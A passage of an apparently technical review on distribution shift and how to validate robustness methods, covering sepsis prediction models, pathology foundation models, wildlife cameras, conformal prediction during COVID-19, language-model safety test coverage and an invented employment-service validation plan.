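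Part of this drop may have causes other than a shift. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model generalised poorly, but also that the choice of outcome labels and the use of antibiotics as an input contributed to the discrepancy. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by using the order as a sign of that suspicion, much as the X-ray model relied on chest tubes. Such a model is less useful before treatment starts, when a warning would help.

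Epic's second version, from 2022, is a tree ensemble that customers can fine-tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each fine-tuned it first.

| Health system | AUC | Alert score that finds 60% of sepsis cases | Visits with sepsis | Flagged visits with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
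| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

These AUCs roughly match the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. The improvement may come from fine-tuning, the new type of model, or the changes to its inputs and labels. Wong and colleagues could not separate these explanations because no site ran the new version without fine-tuning.

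The table also shows that hospitals need different alert thresholds to find the same share of sepsis cases, which AUC does not measure. Emory finds 60% of its cases with a threshold of 37, while Michigan needs a threshold of 14. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth.

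WILDS and WhyShift contain no hospital records. TableShift is the closest of the benchmarks discussed so far because it has a sepsis task. Camelyon17 also tests a model at a new hospital, but its labels come from pathologists who examined the tissue. The sepsis label depends partly on which tests and drugs the doctors ordered.

Patel and colleagues also pooled outside tests of other Epic models, and the drops differ greatly.

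| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model barely lost accuracy, so it would not qualify for WILDS under its selection rules. The drop for the end-of-life model is hard to interpret because two of the three outside studies included only cancer patients. Those two found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while a study of 215,731 people aged 65 or over found 0.82. Ranking patients by risk is harder when nearly all are seriously ill, and a model trained on cancer patients might have done little better on them.

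### Pathology models across medical centres

Pathology foundation models are large networks that developers pretrain on tissue slides and then adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the features that ten of these models compute. In most of the models, images clustered more clearly by medical centre than by biological class.

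*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reviews this work, adds that the centre could be predicted from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one model. The models' classification errors also reflected similarities between images from the same centre. In a later comparison by Kömen and colleagues, 20 models had robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust.

These results do not necessarily conflict with Koyun's finding that the best pathology models rank Camelyon17 patches almost perfectly at a new hospital. A model's features can identify the hospital without causing errors, as long as the classifier built on them does not use that information. The classifier is likely to use it if hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data.

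Suppose 80% of slides from centre A show cancer, and 20% of slides from centre B do. A classifier that uses only the stain, and predicts cancer for every slide from A, is right on 80% of A's slides. At a third centre with a stain like A's, where 20% of slides show cancer, it is right on only 20%. Koh and colleagues balanced tumour and normal patches in Camelyon17's training and test sets, so Camelyon17 is a weak test of this problem.

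Camelyon17 does contain the differences in staining that affect these models, but the scanner and the patients can change between its hospitals as well.

A controlled study described in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) changed only the scanner, by digitising the same slides on different devices. AUC remained largely stable, but calibration shifted, so the same predicted probability corresponded to a different actual risk. A hospital that replaces its scanner could therefore need a new cut-off even if the model still ranks its slides correctly.

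Correcting colour may also help less in practice than it did on Camelyon17. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues normalised the stains and corrected the features for differences between centres, but performance still dropped from one centre to another. All of these studies used stored slides, so they show what could go wrong in a clinic but not how often patients have been misdiagnosed.

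### Wildlife recognition on new cameras

Ecologists typically train a recognition model on photos from existing camera traps and then use it on photos from new ones. iWildCam reproduces this situation closely. The model has to recognise 182 species, and it loses about a third of its score at new cameras.

Koh and colleagues attribute the problem to differences in light, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation, and in how often each animal appears. Most of these change the images but not which animal they show, so they are X-shifts. The last is a label shift, which can lower the accuracy of a model whose predictions are skewed towards the animals common at its training cameras.

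The benchmark could understate the accuracy drop for a project in a new region, because its test cameras come from the same overall collection as its training cameras. A team that starts work in another country may find backgrounds and species the model has not seen. A project that counts only a few common animals might see a smaller drop than the benchmark's, because the benchmark's score gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

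### A supply chain during COVID-19

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined a sudden change using supply-chain records. Eight models each predicted one detail of an order, such as its payment terms or shipping point. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July, and tested them on later ones.

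The study used conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer uses calibration data to choose a cutoff for including answers, so that the set contains the right answer in a target share of cases, here 90%. The actual share is called coverage, and it can fall below the target if new records differ from the calibration data.

| Detail to predict | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 | Change in accuracy (points) |
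| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | +4.0 |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | +11.9 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | +1.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | +13.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | +63.4 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | −8.7 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | +7.6 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | −0.2 |

All eight tasks used data from the same months of the pandemic, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points. When Lee repeated the test on records from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2.0 points. This suggests that ordinary change from one half-year to the next does not fully explain the large drops, although the repeat test also used a shorter training period.

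Lee attributes the worst results to models' heavy reliance on a single column, such as a transaction number, whose values were nearly all new in the test data. But the paper's list of six columns for the sales tasks doesn't include a transaction number. New transaction numbers would also appear in any year, so they cannot by themselves explain why the earlier test went well.

The failures may have been less severe than they appear, because accuracy rose in six of the eight tasks, including the three where coverage collapsed. Lee interprets these collapses as confident errors, but the scoring rule could also explain them. The rule adds up the model's probabilities, starting with the most likely answer, and keeps each answer whose running total stays within the limit. If the limit is 0.95 and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.97, the rule keeps no answers, unless the software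 always keeps the top one. A model that became more confident and more often right could therefore lose coverage.

The size of the drop also depended on the model, even between two tree ensembles, LightGBM and CatBoost. For shipping conditions, coverage fell by 71.6 points with LightGBM and 1.1 points with CatBoost. For the shipping point, it fell by 18.5 points with LightGBM and 61.8 points with CatBoost.

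Lee ran a similar test on two WILDS datasets. Coverage rose by 0.7 points on CivilComments and fell by 0.4 points on Amazon. These small changes don't show that the shifts in WILDS are mild, because coverage is an average over all test examples, while WILDS scores CivilComments on the worst group and Amazon on the reviewer at the 10th percentile. CivilComments also has only two possible answers, and Lee excludes tasks with so few answers from the main analysis because this kind of failure can hardly occur in them.

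Neither WILDS nor WhyShift isolates a sudden event of this kind. FMoW and WhyShift's insurance task compare earlier years with later ones, but many changes accumulate in between.

### Patterns that a fixed source and target leave out

Comparing a model's accuracy in two periods shows how much it lost, but not when. Suppose one model loses a point of accuracy each year for five years and another loses five points in a single week. A benchmark that tests both at the end would show the same drop. Retraining every year would limit the damage in the first case, while the second requires monitoring that raises an alarm within days. The standard scores for FMoW and WhyShift don't separate results by year, but both contain data from several years, so researchers could score each year separately to study gradual drift.

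Columns can also disappear, for example when a sensor breaks, but the tasks in WhyShift have the same columns in the source and the target. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for missing columns, removes columns from the test data of 12 datasets and fills the gaps with the average value from the training data, or the most frequent value for categories. On yes-or-no tasks, LightGBM lost 6.5% of its accuracy when 20% of the columns were missing and 31% when 80% were. TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables, lost 2.2% and 6.6%. This smaller loss doesn't make TabLLM the better choice, because a model that starts out less accurate has less accuracy to lose.

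Values in deployed systems are often not missing at random. Epic's new sepsis model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The AUC of 0.82 at Michigan leaves out nearly a third of the sepsis cases there. Patients who don't get an early blood count may differ from those who do, and replacing the missing result with an average would hide any such difference.

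Cheng and colleagues did not test the effect of adding columns. They note that a model usually doesn't use new columns, so its accuracy doesn't fall. But a new column can be valuable if the developer retrains the model, as English proficiency was for the income classifier in Puerto Rico.

A model's own predictions can also change the data. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would meet this definition anyway. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for five more patients whose organs are failing for another reason, 25 will meet it. The share of alerts counted as correct rises from 20% to 25%, although the model is no better. A useful alert can also count as a false alarm if early treatment prevents the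 patient from ever meeting the definition.

Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, and all four health systems had already used alerts from the first version. This makes a large distortion less likely, but it doesn't rule out effects that cancel out. WILDS, WhyShift and TabFSBench cannot reproduce this kind of feedback because their data are fixed before anyone runs a model on them.

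The way an organisation records its data can change even if the things it records do not. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which a switch between two electronic record systems lowered a model's performance, and they note that clinical definitions of outcomes also change. The census tasks in WhyShift avoid most of this problem because the data come from one survey. The comparison between states is therefore cleaner, but it is less like a comparison between hospitals that keep their records differently.

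Changes in how data are recorded also make it hard to learn from deployed systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses California's reports on self-driving cars, which listed each time a car left automated mode during testing. A company that tests on easy roads will report fewer of these events than one that tests in a busy city, even if its cars are no better. California has since changed its reporting rules, so a difference between years may reflect the rules rather than the cars. Differences between the sepsis studies may likewise reflect their different patients and methods.

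Finally, several of these changes can happen together. WILDS covers this pattern better than it covers the others, because some of its datasets test models on new domains and emphasize the worst-performing group. Koh and colleagues found that domain and subpopulation shifts made each other worse in PovertyMap and FMoW. They did not in Amazon, where the differences between reviewers were about the same whether or not the reviewers were new. Testing each shift separately is therefore not enough to predict their combined effect.

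### Safety tests and user traffic for language models

For many language models, even the source distribution is unclear. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers of leading vision-language models do not give access to their training data, so outside researchers cannot check directly whether a test image is new to the model. They can, however, compare test prompts with the prompts people send to chatbots.

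*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares user queries with prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets that test whether a model will produce harmful answers. The 9,089 queries were sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the safety prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. On a measure based on meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

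Some of this difference is unsurprising because prompts about harmful activities share a subject, while ordinary queries range from recipes to programming. The 0.057 would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for how similar ordinary queries are to one another, which may also be low. By another measure, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from the user queries, so they don't form one compact group.

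Related test prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If AdvBench's 520 prompts come in families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they provide roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts.

Because the test prompts differ from user traffic, a perfect score can prove only so much. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, its rate of harmful answers on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. Kaur shows that this result gives no upper limit for a different mix of prompts without some assumption that connects the two mixes. For example, a model that fails only on requests in a language missing from the test would get a perfect score, however many of its users write in that language.

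Kaur cautions that the LMSYS queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how closely the safety prompts resemble those of real attackers. Designers of such tests intend them to be unlike ordinary traffic. A test's prompts could differ greatly from everyday queries and still resemble hostile ones, which matter more for catastrophic risks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

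### What a sample of natural shifts can still reveal

No benchmark can sample next year's hospitals, customers or pandemics, so it is unfair to criticise WILDS or WhyShift for not doing so. Their defenders can argue that a varied sample of natural shifts still exposes fragile models. If a tumour detector does much worse at a new hospital than at those that supplied its training data, its developers can look for the cause before they sell it.

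The pathology results support this argument. Camelyon17 has data from only five hospitals, but it showed that models were sensitive to differences between medical centres, and researchers later found the same sensitivity in much larger models. The benchmark could show this without including the hospitals where those models would be used.

A good result is weaker evidence. Performance can hold up for one prediction task and fall for another, even when the same company supplies both models, as happened with Epic's. In Lee's study, CatBoost did much better than LightGBM on one task and much worse on another after the same event. A developer who had tested the models on only one of these tasks could easily have chosen the wrong one for the other. The argument also doesn't extend to missing columns or feedback, since a model can do well on every dataset in WILDS without being tested on either.

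## What it takes to validate a robustness method

Researchers usually test a new robustness method by comparing it with ERM on a benchmark. But methods rank differently on different shifts, and deployed systems face changes that no benchmark contains, so a higher score is weak evidence that the method will help in a new hospital or state. Researchers have proposed three kinds of stronger evidence: results on a broad suite of datasets with a leaderboard, results on a benchmark built around one harmful shift, and a study of the deployment.

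### Which test supports which claim

The best argument for a broad suite is that it lets researchers measure progress. Gardner and colleagues write that shared benchmarks have been essential for measuring how much accuracy falls under shift and whether new methods reduce the loss. If everyone uses the same data, splits and scores, researchers have less freedom to pick datasets that favor their own method. Koh and colleagues therefore ask developers to test on every WILDS dataset to which a method applies, though they would still consider a large gain on one type of shift a substantial advance.

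A benchmark suite can support the claim that a method beats ERM on the datasets in it. It is weaker evidence about new applications, even if we treat the datasets as a random sample. Suppose a method is no better than ERM and has a 50% chance of beating it on each of ten datasets. It has a 5.5% chance of winning on at least eight. If a leaderboard includes 20 such methods, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them wins on eight or more.

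A suite that contains only harmful shifts also can't show whether a method lowers accuracy when a shift is harmless. The 14 datasets in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of how to detect harmful shifts in tabular foundation models, have shifts that range from catastrophic to benign. The datasets include Camelyon17, CivilComments and census income data.

Salaudeen and colleagues give the best reason for building a benchmark around a specified shift, which is that if shortcuts still work in the target data, the benchmark can't show the benefit of avoiding them. They suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how a shortcut relates to the outcome. Success on such a benchmark supports the claim that a method relies less on that kind of shortcut, but doesn't show how often the shortcut fails in deployment.

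The case for studying the deployment is simpler, because only data from the target are certain to contain the shift that occurs there. Liu and colleagues want developers to find out what changed before they choose a remedy. Such a study can support a claim about one place and period, which is what a hospital needs when deciding whether to use a model. But it requires labelled target data, and its findings may not apply even to a nearby hospital.

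A researcher who proposes a general method and a hospital that wants to buy a model therefore need different evidence. Lin and colleagues suggest writing an "evaluation contract", which specifies the outcome, the deployment conditions and the comparison that a claim depends on. For a robustness method, the contract should also state what the developer knew about the target.

### Choosing settings without looking at the target

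Researchers typically train a model with many settings and keep the version that scores best on validation data. Where those data come from affects what the final test score means.

| Validation data | Example | Labels needed beyond the training domains | What the test score measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Main WhyShift results | None | Accuracy in a place about which the developer knows nothing |
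| A separate domain | WILDS | Some from another domain | Accuracy in an unknown place, after practice on a similar shift |
| Target | WhyShift's "oracle" | Some from the target | Accuracy after tuning for that place |

Liu and colleagues compared four selection rules for the move from California to Puerto Rico. Three used only Californian data and chose the version with either the highest average accuracy, the smallest difference between subgroups or the highest accuracy on the worst subgroup. Their results did not differ significantly. The fourth, an oracle rule, chose the version with the highest accuracy on validation data from Puerto Rico, and it substantially improved both the DRO methods and the tree ensembles. The methods that rebalance the training data gained little from it, so poor settings probably did not limit their performance.

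Koh and colleagues validate on a separate domain. In iWildCam, for example, the training, validation and test photos come from different cameras. A developer can do something similar before launch. The validation cameras differ from the training cameras much as the test cameras do, but validating on a separate domain works less well when the validation and test domains depart from the training domain in different ways. On Camelyon17, the model trained in the ordinary way was much more accurate at the validation hospital than at the test hospital, so settings that suit one may not suit the other.

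Choosing settings on the separate domain also gives every method some information about shifts. Koh and colleagues note that even ERM, which ignores domain labels in training, uses them mildly when they choose its settings this way. With the WhyShift data, a researcher could follow the same protocol by training on California, choosing settings on Texas and testing on Puerto Rico.

Reporting an oracle score as robustness to an unknown target is misleading because the model was selected using labels from that target. For example, if one version of a model predicted a low income for everyone, oracle selection would favor it for Puerto Rico, but only because the validation labels already show that most incomes there are low.

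Oracle selection also favours methods whose results vary widely. Suppose versions of method A are between 68% and 72% accurate on the target, and those of method B between 60% and 80%. If source accuracy doesn't predict target accuracy, a developer who selects on the source can expect about 70% from either method. Oracle selection would give 72% for A and 80% for B. Liu and colleagues found that DRO methods were very sensitive to their settings, so this bias matters for their comparison.

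An oracle score is still useful because it estimates how well a method could do with ideal settings. If a method does badly even then, better tuning won't fix it. But the score must come from different target records than those used to select the settings, especially when the validation set is small. If 200 versions of a method are each 75% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will get about 94% of 32 validation records right by luck. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

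### Finding where the relation changed in Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues used the Californian income classifier to show what a study of one deployment could look like. They had 4,000 records from Puerto Rico, and DISDE had attributed most of the accuracy drop there to a Y|X-shift. Their next step was to find the people for whom the relation between record and income had changed most, with the following algorithm:

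1. Train a classifier to estimate whether a record comes from California or Puerto Rico.
2. Use its estimates to weight the records, as DISDE does, so that both places have the same mix of inputs.
3. Train one income model, f_P, on the weighted Californian records and another, f_Q, on the weighted Puerto Rican ones.
4. Calculate the gap |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| for every record x, and train a small decision tree to predict the gap from the columns.
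5. Report the branches of the tree where the predicted gap is at least some threshold b.

Suppose f_P gives a manager with a degree an 80% chance of a high income and f_Q gives the same manager 30%, a gap of 0.5. For a cleaner, the chances are 10% and 5%, a gap of 0.05. The tree uses simple rules to separate records like the manager's from records like the cleaner's, and each split is chosen to make the average gaps on the two sides as different as possible.

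With XGBoost as the income model, the rules picked out college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law or education. With a neural network, they picked out college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than 35 hours a week in any occupation. Liu and colleagues based their guess about language on the occupations, but only the XGBoost rules include occupation. Both sets of rules also include sex, which the language explanation doesn't account for.

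The algorithm does not test whether the gap is real. It always finds a branch with the largest gap, even if f_P and f_Q differ only because they were trained on different random samples. Liu and colleagues observed that XGBoost and LightGBM easily overfit when used to train f_Q on few target records, and used a random forest instead in their data-collection experiment. They also sketch a version without f_Q, which looks for target records where f_P's predictions are far from the actual outcomes. That version needs fewer labels, but it would also pick out people whose incomes are hard to predict in both places.

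*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with statistical tests. The user of its method, SHIFT, sets a minimum group size and a tolerable increase in loss. SHIFT then tests whether any group of at least that size has a larger increase because of an X-shift, and does the same for a Y|X-shift. If it finds such a group, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the increase.

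SHIFT can reveal harm to a subgroup that an average hides. In the paper's example, a readmission model is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, but accuracy may have fallen by much more than 2 points for some group of patients. SHIFT's second stage flags a set of variables as a possible explanation when a test fails to rule it out. These results need care when the sample is small, because the test can then rule out few explanations.

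### Collecting records or adding a column

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies based on the region. In one, they added 250 records from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, chosen either at random from the whole territory or only from the region. They trained logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost, using settings already chosen on Californian data. The region's records improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the random ones did, and the same was true when they added 100, 200 or 300 records.

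A rough calculation shows why so few records can matter. If 5% of people in each place belong to the region, about 1,000 of the 20,000 Californian training records come from it. A random sample of 250 Puerto Ricans adds about 12 more, but 250 Puerto Ricans sampled from the region would make up a fifth of its new total.

The experiment doesn't count the labelled target records needed to find the region. A developer who already had labels for 4,000 Puerto Ricans could train on all of them. The approach would save money only if a much smaller first sample were enough to find the region, which Liu and colleagues did not test. They also warn that collecting data from a specific group can raise privacy concerns and harm vulnerable people.

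The other remedy was adding the column on English proficiency, which cut the accuracy drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The reported accuracies in Puerto Rico, 71.8% before the change and 79.7% after it, imply slightly smaller drops of 9.6 and 1.8 points. But predicting a low income for everyone is right for 89.4% of Puerto Ricans, so even with the new column the regret was at least 9.7 points.

Liu and colleagues chose the column because they knew that Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, and the column did not help in South Dakota. They meant the case as a heuristic illustration, and it works well as one. To test the language explanation properly, a researcher could predict which of the other states should benefit from the column, then check them all.

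### Adapting a model with a few target labels

Zeng and colleagues assume that no model can generalise to a completely unknown place, so they look for models that adapt quickly. Their study covers 7,650 pairs of states, 22 algorithms and 261,000 model configurations. They used a language model to compute numerical features (embeddings) from each record, hoping that its general knowledge would partly make up for missing variables.

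Embeddings alone gave uneven results. Zeng and colleagues compared the embedding model with methods that use the original columns. The next table shows how often the embedding model came first, counting only the pairs in which the best method led the runner-up by more than one point.

| Task | Embeddings alone | After training on 32 target records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address | 78% | 86% |
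| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

They also examined the 500 pairs with the largest Y|X part in each task, using macro F1, which gives both outcomes equal weight. In these pairs, embeddings raised a neural network's score by 2.4 points on income and 9.9 points on address, but lowered it on insurance. Training on 32 labelled target records then raised the insurance score by 5.4 points, which put the model 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost.

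These gains required more than 32 labelled target records. Every method, including the models without adaptation, used another 32 to choose its settings, a procedure that Zeng and colleagues call "near-oracle". The model with the 2.2-point lead over XGBoost therefore used 64 target labels, while XGBoost used 32. The validation records also contained equal numbers of each outcome. In Puerto Rico, where 10.6% of people have high incomes, a developer would need to label about 150 random records to find 16 such people.

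One of their experiments does hold the number of labels fixed. They gave the embedding model 64 target records and either used all of them to choose settings or used half to choose settings and half for training. Splitting the records worked much better on address and insurance, and slightly better on income. This is good evidence that the model learned something from the target records that it could not have gained from better settings.

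Later work supports adaptation but leaves the role of embeddings uncertain. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out that Zeng and colleagues used only one embedding model, and that little is known about how other models behave under tabular shifts. In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026), a simple nearest-neighbour classifier with few labels did much better on embeddings than on the original columns, but its performance was still far from satisfactory without further adaptation.

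*AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested strategies for adapting models to new hospitals and found that none was best for every task. Data from a few patients are not enough to choose reliably between strategies. In some of the paper's tests, only one to six of the available patients had the outcome being predicted. With one such patient, AUC is the share of the other patients that the model ranks below that patient, so replacing that patient can reverse the ranking of two strategies.

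Their system therefore combines several strategies. It gives less weight to a strategy whose advantage disappears when one patient is left out, and falls back on a default if the evidence is too weak. With 64 patients from a new intensive care unit, it had a mean AUC of 0.701 on six tasks, compared with 0.656 for the best alternative. The researchers used separate patients for adaptation and evaluation, but also used this hospital's data to develop the system, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

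Excluding adaptation from robustness would be too strict, because some Y|X-shifts are impossible to handle without information from the target. But a model that needs 64 labels from a new hospital isn't ready on its first day there, and some outcomes take months to observe. The fairest solution is to report accuracy with several numbers of target labels, starting at zero, and to give ERM the same labels each time. A method that beats ERM only at zero labels is useful until labels arrive.

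### A validation plan for an employment service

Suppose an employment service predicts who will still be out of work a year after registering, so it can offer them early coaching. It has 60,000 labelled records from five inland regions and wants to use its model in a coastal region with many tourists. A research team proposes a neural network trained with DRO. The figures in this example are invented.

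The team starts by listing the changes it expects and their likely effects.

| Expected change | Type | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants are older | X-shift | Reweight the inland records |
| More people have worked in hotels or fishing, which are rare inland | X-shift | Label more records from these jobs |
| Many hotel workers find work again each spring | Y given X | Add a column for seasonal contracts |
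| The coastal office records training courses differently | Depends on the records | Convert both to one format |

DRO might help with older applicants and rare jobs. It cannot learn about spring hiring from inland records, so the team predicts it will not help there. Writing these predictions down in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result.

Next, the team divides the data. It uses records from four inland regions for training and those from the fifth for choosing settings. The coastal office has 6,000 labelled records from earlier applicants. The team uses 2,000 for the final test, 3,800 to train a reference model and 200 to test adaptation. Each outcome takes a year to observe, so the labelled records are all at least a year old and the team can't use them to detect a change in the past few months.

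The baseline is the same neural network trained with ERM and tuned over the same number of configurations. Wang and colleagues found that model class and settings can affect performance more than the ambiguity set does, so if the team compared a carefully tuned DRO network with an untuned ERM network, it could mistake the benefit of tuning for a benefit of DRO. The team also runs XGBoost, which the service might prefer to either network.

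The team then uses DISDE to attribute the drop. Like Cai and colleagues, it measures accuracy only on held-out records, so that overfitting isn't mistaken for a shift. It reports the accuracy of both models at each stage.

| Test data | ERM | DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inland records | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| Inputs common in both places, inland outcomes | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Inputs common in both places, coastal outcomes | 73.0% | 71.7% |
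| Coastal records | 70.0% | 71.5% |

Accuracy drops by 10.0 points for ERM and 6.5 points for DRO. More than half of this difference comes from DRO's lower accuracy inland. On the coast, DRO is 1.5 points better, and the last two rows show that the gain comes from inputs that are rare inland. For inputs common in both places, ERM is more accurate. The change in outcomes lowers ERM's accuracy by 5.0 points and DRO's by 4.8, so DRO barely reduces the effect of the Y|X-shift, as the team predicted.

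Each of these figures needs a confidence interval, and Namkoong explains in his talk how to calculate one for DISDE's terms. If the 5.0 points had an interval from −1 to 11, the team could not tell whether the relation had changed.

To compute regret, the team trains the same kind of network on the 3,800 coastal records. This reference model is 77.0% accurate on the final test, so regret is 7.0 points for ERM and 5.5 for DRO. DRO therefore removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss. The team also trains a second reference on half of those records. If that model is 75.5% accurate, more data would probably improve the full reference too, so the true regrets are probably higher than these estimates.

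The difference between the two methods needs its own confidence interval. Of the 2,000 test records, DRO alone is right on 115 and ERM alone on 85. DRO's gain is therefore 30 records, or 1.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 2.9 points. The interval accounts for randomness in which records were chosen for the test but not for randomness in training, so the team trains each model five times and reports how much the difference varies.

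Finally, the team repeats the comparison with different amounts of target information.

| Use of coastal labels | ERM | DRO | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.0% | 71.5% | 1.5 |
| 200 for choosing settings | 71.8% | 73.0% | 1.2 |
| 100 for settings and 100 for training | 74.0% | 74.1% | 0.1 |

With 200 labels, the choice between DRO and ERM hardly matters. The service should therefore compare the cost of labelling with the cost of adding a seasonal-contract column, which might reduce the loss from Y|X shift that DRO did not remove.

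If the team repeats the study in other regions, it should group the results by whether the change in P(X) or in P(Y|X) accounts for more of the performance drop. Grouping them by the name of the setting is not enough. Loza and colleagues, for example, describe their three tasks as label, socioeconomic and geographic shifts, but a socioeconomic or geographic difference can change P(X), P(Y|X) or both. Results from one coastal region support a claim about that region only. To claim that DRO helps on coasts in general, the team would need to test several coastal regions, and the confidence interval should reflect how much the gain varies between them.
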